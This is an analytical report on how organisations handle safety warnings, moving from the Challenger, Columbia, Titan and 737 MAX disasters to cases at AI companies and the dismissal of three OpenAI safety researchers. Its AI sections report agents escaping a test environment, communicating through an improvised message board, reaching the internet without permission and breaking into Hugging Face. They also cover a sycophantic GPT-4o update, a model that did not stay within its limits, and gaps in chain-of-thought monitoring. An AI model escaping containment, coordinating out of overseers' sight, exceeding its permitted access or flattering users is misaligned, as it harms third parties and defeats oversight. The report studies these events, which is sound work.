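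However, warnings reached Rush despite any fear of dismissal. He had Lochridge's report, the refusal in 2019, and an e-mail from an experienced submersible pilot who had heard cracking in the first hull and suspected a defect. More than 20 specialists had also signed a letter urging him to follow the industry's usual practices. But he trusted the acoustic system to warn him before the hull failed. The dismissals probably did less to limit what Rush heard than to reduce the number of people with the standing to stop him. This fits the model by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in which dissenters restrain a leader only if he cannot proceed without them.

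In response to the findings, an OceanGate spokesperson confirmed that the company had wound down its operations and had been cooperating with the investigation (Michigan Public, 2025).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

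The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020, obtained a survey of these employees that Boeing had carried out in November 2016. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

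Boeing collected these answers almost two years before the first crash, so hindsight about the disaster could not have shaped them. That makes the survey better evidence of fear than most testimony given after an accident. But the respondents worked on Boeing's aircraft in general, not only the MAX, and the 29% were worried about reporting instances of pressure, which isn't the same as being afraid to report a hazard.

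The committee found specific warnings about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2015 an engineer asked in an e-mail whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. Boeing kept the design because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. No dismissal is known to have preceded either decision, and the committee put much more weight on Boeing's race to compete with Airbus and its wish to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. In response to the report, Boeing acknowledged mistakes and said it had learned hard lessons.

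Congress also ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture by a panel of outside experts, who reported in February 2024. They found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety. They also found that some employees doubted the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. By then Boeing had reorganised the unit that works on the FAA's behalf, so that its members answered less directly to managers with an interest in the outcome. The panel thought this had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for interference and retaliation, because managers could still affect the engineers' salaries and layoff rankings.

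### The order of events in the four cases

| Case | When the advice was rejected or lost | Dismissal or reassignment | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The night before launch, January 1986 | Thiokol reassigned Boisjoly and McDonald that spring | After |
| Columbia | During the flight, January 2003 | None known among the engineers who wanted images | Not at all |
| Titan | 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2023 | OceanGate dismissed two directors, in January 2018 and July 2019 | After each man's own warning, but before the later ones |
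| 737 MAX | During design and certification, before March 2017 | None known to have preceded the decisions on MCAS | Not established, though staff reported fear in 2016 |

The Titan case is the only one in which a dismissal could have caused the loss of advice that bore directly on the accident, and even there Rush had rejected each man's advice before dismissing him. The two shuttle cases show that an organisation can lose vital advice in a single evening, or over a couple of weeks, while all its advisers are still in their posts.

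### Hindsight, and the warnings nobody investigates

Readers of these cases know how they ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group to judge in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. They told another group that the flood had happened, and most of that group judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution.

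In hindsight, people can also mistake a warning about one hazard for a prediction of another. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged Boeing in June 2018 to stop the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Boeing kept it running, Pierson retired that August, and the first MAX crash came in October. Pierson's warning was about production quality, but official investigators traced the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS and the way crews and airlines dealt with it. Boeing denied any link between his concerns and the crashes. The crashes do not prove that he was right about the factory, though he may well have been.

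Accident investigations also suffer from selection bias, as studies of exposed fraud do. Suppose engineers object before 100 launches, leaders overrule them every time, and three of the launches end in disaster. Investigators will find an overruled warning before each of the three accidents, and nobody will investigate the other 97 launches. Anyone who reads only the accident reports will think the engineers were always right, even though 97% of their warnings came before a safe flight.

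That would not make the leaders' decisions sensible. If one in 1,000 launches fails when nobody objects but 30 in 1,000 fail when someone does, launching over an objection carries a 3% chance of killing the crew, which is a good reason to wait for warmer weather. But nobody could calculate either failure rate from the accidents alone, without a complete record of objections that includes those made before uneventful flights.

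The same gap affects what investigators say about organisations. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* recounts Gehman's remark that a report on all the good things NASA does would be thicker than the one he was holding. Mulloy's testimony that his level regularly settled problems without telling Aldrich may be the most awkward evidence here. If he was right, NASA's managers had also kept arguments to themselves before many successful launches. The habit may still have been dangerous, but we can't judge how dangerous it was from its presence before Challenger's last flight.

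Advice that leaders accept is the least visible kind. If OceanGate had abandoned its plans to dive to the Titanic after its engineering director's refusal in 2019, nobody would have died, the Coast Guard would have had nothing to investigate, and the refusal would probably have remained a private argument at a small company.

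## Cases at AI companies where safety advice was overruled or followed

Outsiders rarely learn how AI companies decide whether to act on safety advice. Lawsuits, leaked e-mails and the companies' own reports have revealed a few such decisions, most of them at OpenAI. In two of these cases, by some accounts, leaders rejected a warning months before serious harm occurred. In others, internal findings led OpenAI to stop training its most advanced models and to shelve a release.

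### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the chats, and some urged senior managers to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

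OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not found planning credible and imminent enough to meet that threshold. If that is the whole explanation, OpenAI rejected the advice on its merits.

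Accounts differ on who made the decision and whether anyone was overruled. The Decoder reports that some staff wanted a referral and management refused. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, summarises the same Wall Street Journal report differently, saying that the dozen employees debated the matter and decided against a referral themselves. Bond reports that the people who sued OpenAI in September 2026 allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled it.

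The claim about Lehane is weaker than it first sounds, because one complaint makes it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their clients believe but cannot yet vouch for directly. The complaint says that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was absolutely false that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself, and that public relations played no part. The statements that Bond quotes include neither the name of the person who decided nor a denial that the investigators recommended a referral. Kwon could therefore be right about Lehane even if someone else overruled the team.

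The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's leaders vetoed the referral to protect the company's reputation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026), but the courts have not settled the question. OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 3 December a judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs with only narrow redactions (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

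The logs should help outsiders judge how alarming the chats were, provided the chats reviewers could read in June 2025 are kept separate from later ones. Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI says it did not know about it until after the shooting. But the logs cannot show what the reviewers recommended or who answered them. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over information about its policies and practices, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

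Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, makes a serious case for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. He argues that a low one would expose innocent users to police investigations and encourage companies to monitor their customers more closely. The same standard would presumably apply to e-mails, text messages and stored documents, and so to nearly everything people write. He thinks the company should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it.

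Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule that catches five of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the company would report about 105 people to the police. Under a looser rule that catches nine and wrongly flags 10%, it would report about 1,008. The looser rule could help stop four more attackers, but the company would also report about 900 more people who weren't going to attack anyone. A reviewer who wanted to report a particular account might still have been right, because choosing a general rule doesn't settle how to read that account's chats.

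British Columbia, which is also suing, disputes the privacy argument. It points out that OpenAI already had the user's name, e-mail address and approximate location, and that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. According to Tom's Hardware, the policy did not require OpenAI to call the police. The policy therefore does not show that OpenAI should have made the referral.

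OpenAI has since moved towards the view of the staff who wanted to call the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be close to violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. She added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would tell the police about the account it banned in June 2025.

The date of that change matters because, if the new criteria were in force before the shooting, a second look at accounts banned under the old ones might have turned up Van Rootselaar's in time. O'Leary wrote in late February 2026 that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests a date before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before. The minister later said that OpenAI would review earlier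 cases under the new standard, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not specifically confirm this.

In April, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The apology came after eight deaths, and OpenAI refined its new rule with the shooting in mind, so both are weak evidence of how the chats looked in June 2025. They do show that the company now thinks a referral would have been better.

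None of these accounts mentions a reviewer being dismissed or reassigned before the decision. Staff noticed the danger and, in most accounts, urged people who could make a referral to do so.

### Warnings about the monitoring of tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Months earlier, two employees had written to top executives that they worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say no new security measures followed.

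The executives received the warning and rejected it because of the schedule, so the advice was overruled rather than simply ignored, as the headline suggests. As reported, they did not dispute that the monitoring was poor. This differs importantly from Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI says it looked at the danger and found it below the threshold. The full e-mails might include arguments that the newspaper's summary leaves out.

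DT Next's full reprint of the New York Times article includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also acknowledged that it needed to move faster on security and said it had slowed some AI development. The employees spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to discuss the matter, and the New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so the evidence that somebody gave this advice is stronger than in the Tumbler Ridge case.

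OpenAI's investigation found other missed signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent (an AI system that works through a task by itself) using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to the message board. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test.

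In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and let testing resume, and the break-in followed within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

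The late-May observation seems to have got lost between teams. It does not quite count as suppressed advice, because it was not yet a recommendation and there is no sign that anyone hid it or was afraid to pass it on. The on-call staff in June had the information and authority to act, and made what turned out to be a bad judgement. Protection from dismissal would probably not have changed either outcome.

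Better monitoring might have made a difference. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This supports the two employees, although it is not clear whether they had asked for this kind of monitoring. OpenAI also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the version available that spring might have missed something. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted decisively on 27 June.

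OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an engineer who isn't sure now has a reason to stop the test. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch, and were overruled because they couldn't prove that launching was unsafe.

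OpenAI blames the failure on weak escalation and gaps in its safeguards, while its employees blame haste. An outside investigation could have examined both explanations, but OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. The e-mails to executives, the late-May observation and the June alert all came earlier.

Outside researchers who reported security flaws describe a similar reception. When the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems, the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another researcher, Patrick Wardle, said his team's report made no progress in the official system until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company. These researchers had no job at OpenAI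 to lose, so fear of dismissal cannot explain why their warnings were handled slowly.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. The New York Times did not report any earlier warnings from staff at those companies, perhaps because there were none or because nobody told a reporter about them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

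On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

By that account, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

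The testers had not specifically identified sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured it. Much like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, they had a suspicion they could not quantify. A company that held back every update that struck a tester as odd would release very little, so the decision was not absurd. But users' approval was an especially poor check on sycophancy, because people tend to enjoy being flattered, and some of the metrics might have improved as the problem got worse.

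OpenAI said it would in future block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the metrics were good. Its account does not mention any testers being dismissed or reassigned, and their advice reached the people deciding on the launch.

### Older cases from 2023 and 2024

Sun Journal reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the date of GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a party to celebrate the product. The three people who described this asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. A deadline like that can reduce safety advice even if nobody rejects it, because testers with less time will probably find fewer problems to report.

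An older case at Google is harder to classify. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023), a New York Times article by Nico Grant and Karen Weise, reports that two Google reviewers recommended against releasing the chatbot Bard. Two people familiar with the process said that the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks to the document. She also said that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to release Bard because it was an experiment.

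If the two people are right, Gennai suppressed the advice, because the reviewers' conclusion did not reach senior leaders as written. If Gennai is right, she was editing a report that went beyond its brief. Either way, Google's leaders could have read a review of Bard's risks without learning that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

About two years before this decision, Google had parted with both leaders of its ethical AI team in disputed circumstances. The decision is the only one here at a company other than OpenAI known to have followed the loss of prominent internal critics. But those leaders had worked on a different team from the two reviewers, who objected despite the departures.

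Grant and Weise also reported that ethicists and other staff at Microsoft had warned, months before the company released its own chatbot in early 2023, that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. These were broad warnings about effects on society, so it is difficult to say what Microsoft could have done to follow them, other than not launch the chatbot.

### Findings that stopped training and a release

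After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, at what it called significant cost and delay. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August.

The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders would accept a delay for safety, but it is not a clear case of them following advice. OpenAI has not said who recommended the pause, or whether any staff wanted it to last longer. By then the company had publicly admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, so its leaders might have ordered a pause even if nobody on the safety staff had asked for one.

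In September a new model got past the improved safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI reviewed its records, found other unauthorised access it had missed, and paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

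This is the best example here of advice that prevailed before the product reached the public, though the account of the company's motives is its own. The researchers may have recommended shelving the model or may have reported the test results and left the conclusion to their managers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, after the decision, so the dismissals cannot have affected it.

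Within months of rejecting the advice about monitoring, which might have delayed a release, OpenAI accepted findings that led it to give one up. No new protection for advisers is known to have been introduced in between, but OpenAI's models had broken into another company. The researchers also had test results from the model they were worried about, whereas the two employees had warned about a gap in monitoring before anyone knew what it would let through. The two cases don't show whether the breach or the stronger evidence made the difference, but either is a more likely explanation than a change in how safe people felt in their jobs.

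### The four questions applied

| Decision | Record of the advice | Did it reach the decision-maker? | Reason given | Earlier dismissal or reassignment of those who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No police referral, June 2025 | Press reports and court complaints, but no public internal document | Yes, by most accounts, though who decided is disputed | Below the threshold for a referral, and privacy | None reported |
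| No extra monitoring of tests, 2026 | E-mails seen by reporters | Yes | Release schedule | None reported |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's account a week later | Yes | Good test results and user reactions | None reported |
| Release of Bard, 2023 | A review document, described by insiders | Disputed, perhaps only after editing | Reviewers were not meant to advise on release | None reported |
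| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | Yes | Security concerns, which leaders accepted | None reported |

The last column covers only the people who gave the advice. OpenAI had lost other safety staff before its decisions, including the Superalignment researchers who left in 2024. It also dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, before that year's decisions. Those departures could have had a chilling effect on the remaining staff or a selection effect on who remained.

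These cases are poorly suited to detecting either effect, because they became public only after somebody gave advice that a reporter, a lawyer or the company could later describe. The advice reached a decision-maker in nearly every row of the table, as expected from cases selected this way, but this does not mean that most safety advice at these companies gets that far.

Geist wants companies to publish their standards for contacting the police and the number of disclosures they make each year. A company could also publish how many referrals its investigators recommended and how many its leaders refused. Those figures would make the record more complete because they would include accounts that nobody connected with a crime.

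## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals are certain, but whether safety advice had anything to do with them is disputed. The Tumbler Ridge case and the dispute over monitoring tests were about who had rejected a warning, and no adviser is known to have lost a job over either.

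### What the researchers had advised

OpenAI's newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wanted this reasoning to stay readable so that people could catch a model planning something harmful. They also wanted outside evaluators to see enough of OpenAI's systems to judge the company's safety work for themselves.

The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should remain able to monitor a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. Companies had adopted written reasoning largely because it made models better at mathematics and coding, so they might drop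 it if another design worked better.

By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a chat channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. If he did, nobody suppressed this advice while he worked there.

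Korbak's advice concerned METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR, which brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak and Greenblatt exchanged messages through OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

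Wang was best known for promoting "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up. In July she and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating who had leaked the details.

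Security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings at 2 pm. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

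The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and published the letter on 8 October. As Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it, they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. They also wanted written rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. The day before the letter's publication, an OpenAI research leader had told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. On 9 October, OpenAI published a statement defending the dismissals.

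### The two accounts

NPR's report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), published by KJZZ, describes much of the disagreement. Financial Express prints OpenAI's statement in full, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers at some length.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
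| Company rules | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | They worked within the norms of the time |
| Secrets | They mishandled information, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice |
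| Contact with outsiders | Many OpenAI researchers work with safety groups without trouble | They coordinated theirs with board members and top executives |
| Safety concerns | These played no part, and OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising them | The stated reasons were a pretext |
| Explanation | The company generally keeps employment matters private | Nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled |

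Some of these claims are compatible, because Korbak could have followed normal practice and still broken a rule. In their letter, the researchers appeal to working norms, while OpenAI appeals to its policies, and staff can routinely ignore a strict written rule. The letter also describes OpenAI as working out its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along.

Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI gave them similar reasons for dismissing them. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but didn't say which messages it meant. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job.

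Wang says she heard a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT department didn't remove that access when she asked nearly a year earlier. Her phone showed its messages mixed in with her own. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive at once, asked IT again to remove her access, and didn't share what was in the message.

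An OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its case against Wang harder to follow. OpenAI hasn't said whether it objects to something she did with what she read or to something else. It first accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, but its statement of 9 October mentions only handling. The difference may just be loose drafting.

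### What supports the researchers' suspicion

The lack of detail is the most troubling part of OpenAI's case. Privacy is a good reason not to publish an employee's misconduct, but it can't explain why the company would keep the details from those employees. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the researchers with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't. OpenAI said that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described but, as Mowshowitz notes, it did not say whether it had told them what the breach was.

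Even if the dismissals were entirely fair, cautious lawyers might have advised OpenAI to stay silent. Anything the company put in writing could become evidence in a lawsuit, and a precise description of the leaked information might reveal more of it. OpenAI may also have been wary of giving details after it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, when by his account it named the specific offence and looked worse for it.

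The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, because either their advocacy or a leak could explain it. The dismissals came about a month after METR published its damaging report on the breach, while the researchers were pressing for more openness. They also came about a month after a leak about a subject that Balesni had been discussing with the suspected leaker.

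All three were prominent critics. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. It seems unlikely that a neutral investigation would happen to end with the dismissal of three such people.

How unlikely depends on who was at risk of breaking the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety team has 40 researchers, nine of them outspoken critics. If the company picked three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is less than 1%. But researchers who work with outside groups may be more likely than others both to criticise their employer and to break a rule about sharing information. If only ten of the 40 do such work, and six of those ten are critics, the chance that three rule-breakers among the ten are all critics is

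6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 17%

That coincidence is not very surprising. The explanation fits Korbak and Balesni better than it fits Wang, whose alleged offence began with an inbox she had used for recruiting.

### What counts against it

OpenAI had real secrets to protect, since model designs may decide which company wins a very expensive commercial race. Even companies that welcome outside evaluators guard these designs. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, it told its workers to share information with them, except about model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. A rule against discussing model designs with outsiders is therefore not evidence of hostility to safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture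 of OpenAI's infrastructure, which might not mean the design of its models.

OpenAI also had real grounds to fear espionage. On 13 October US prosecutors announced that they had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, staff had been telling OpenAI's leaders since before ChatGPT's launch that the company's controls were too lax. A crackdown on loose handling of information would therefore have given other internal advisers part of what they wanted. The lax controls also weaken any case based on who knew the secret, because anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects.

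Using disappearing messages with someone outside the company could worry any employer, whatever the messages said. The messages are probably gone, including any that might have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI right. But journalists and security researchers often use the feature for ordinary privacy, so its use is weak evidence of a leak.

OpenAI had also tolerated considerable criticism before September. The researchers wrote in their letter that staff could disagree openly and that the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. Wang estimated that 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading AI companies supported the letter on pacing, so signing it cannot by itself explain her dismissal. But a company that wanted to frighten the signatories wouldn't need to dismiss them all.

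OpenAI's public agreement with the letter's recommendations deserves less weight, because the company would have good reason to express it whether it had dismissed the researchers for their advice or for leaking. Only what OpenAI does about the recommendations could help to tell these explanations apart.

### The record that would settle the matter

The most useful document would be the file from OpenAI's internal investigation, if it identifies what information each researcher mishandled, when, and who received it. A reader could compare those details with the written policy then in force. Evidence that Balesni sent Greenblatt details of an unreleased model would make the company's account much stronger, while a file showing only the use of an unapproved app and some missing messages would do the same for the researchers' account.

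Other records could test their defence. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. There should be a message granting that permission, and perhaps a copy of what he sent. There should also be a record, nearly a year old, of Wang's request to IT. It would confirm why she still had access to the inbox, but not what she did with the e-mails.

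Even if all three were proven to have broken a rule, OpenAI could still have used the violations as a pretext, unless it had punished other staff just as severely for using Signal for work or opening a message meant for someone else. The three researchers' treatment could be compared with that of the other people the security team questioned in the same investigation.

It would also help to know who first suggested dismissing the three, and when. If a message from July proposed getting rid of Korbak because of his demands on METR's behalf, it would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The dismissals would be easier to defend if nobody had discussed them before the security team delivered its findings, although executives don't always write down their motives.

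### What happened to their advice

OpenAI limited METR's summer inquiry before it dismissed Korbak, so his dismissal cannot have caused the limits. OpenAI says it supports monitoring, but it has not published a decision on the researchers' proposal to keep models' reasoning readable. The Information's report suggests that the company may already have been moving away from readable reasoning, but Pachocki disputes the report.

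The removal effect probably differs between the two subjects. Balesni wrote the proposal with colleagues, and Pachocki shares at least some of his worry, so the argument still has supporters inside OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry and knew from experience what outside investigators had been unable to see. A replacement could learn that, but might need time to earn the same trust from both OpenAI and METR.

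On 16 November, OpenAI kept at least part of its promise about outsiders by signing agreements for METR and three other organisations to assess its models and safeguards. The dismissed researchers criticised the terms as a retreat from what Sam Altman had promised in September. But Balesni recalls, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that auditors were already bargaining over small improvements in access during the week he left. The restrictive approach was therefore in place before the dismissals could have affected it, though he and Korbak might have won better terms if they had stayed.

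Evidence of a chilling effect is weaker. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand, and he has an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. He could well be right, however, and the colleagues he describes would be taking a risk by confirming it under their own names.

His remark combines two fears with different consequences. OpenAI may think the rule is working if staff have stopped sending sensitive documents to outside researchers, but the company is losing safety advice if they have stopped telling their own managers about hazards. The letter describes a third possibility, that staff no longer know what the rules permit. A researcher who isn't afraid of retaliation might still cancel a useful meeting with METR because nobody can say whether it is allowed. Clear written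 rules would reduce that uncertainty, but would not reassure someone who thinks the company will find a pretext to retaliate anyway.

Current employees' public silence doesn't settle whether the dismissals affected internal safety advice. They may be afraid to comment, have been told not to, or know something that makes the dismissals look fair. It would be more informative to compare how often safety staff objected and asked to consult outsiders before and after the dismissals, but no such figures are public.

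### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit from California

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals "outrageous" after the first reports and wrote that it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. At that point, no one outside the company knew what information the three had allegedly shared. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November.

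*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Full answers would supply much of the missing record. But the lawmakers' letter describes the researchers as "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what the lawmakers were trying to find out.

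The lawmakers also wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise would need careful limits, because a model's design can be both a trade secret and relevant to safety.

OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly. Judging by an earlier exchange, a reply might not have been very informative. Casar wrote to the company in August about the Hugging Face breach and called its response "insufficient" because it left out the logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). According to the October letter, the response also did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring.

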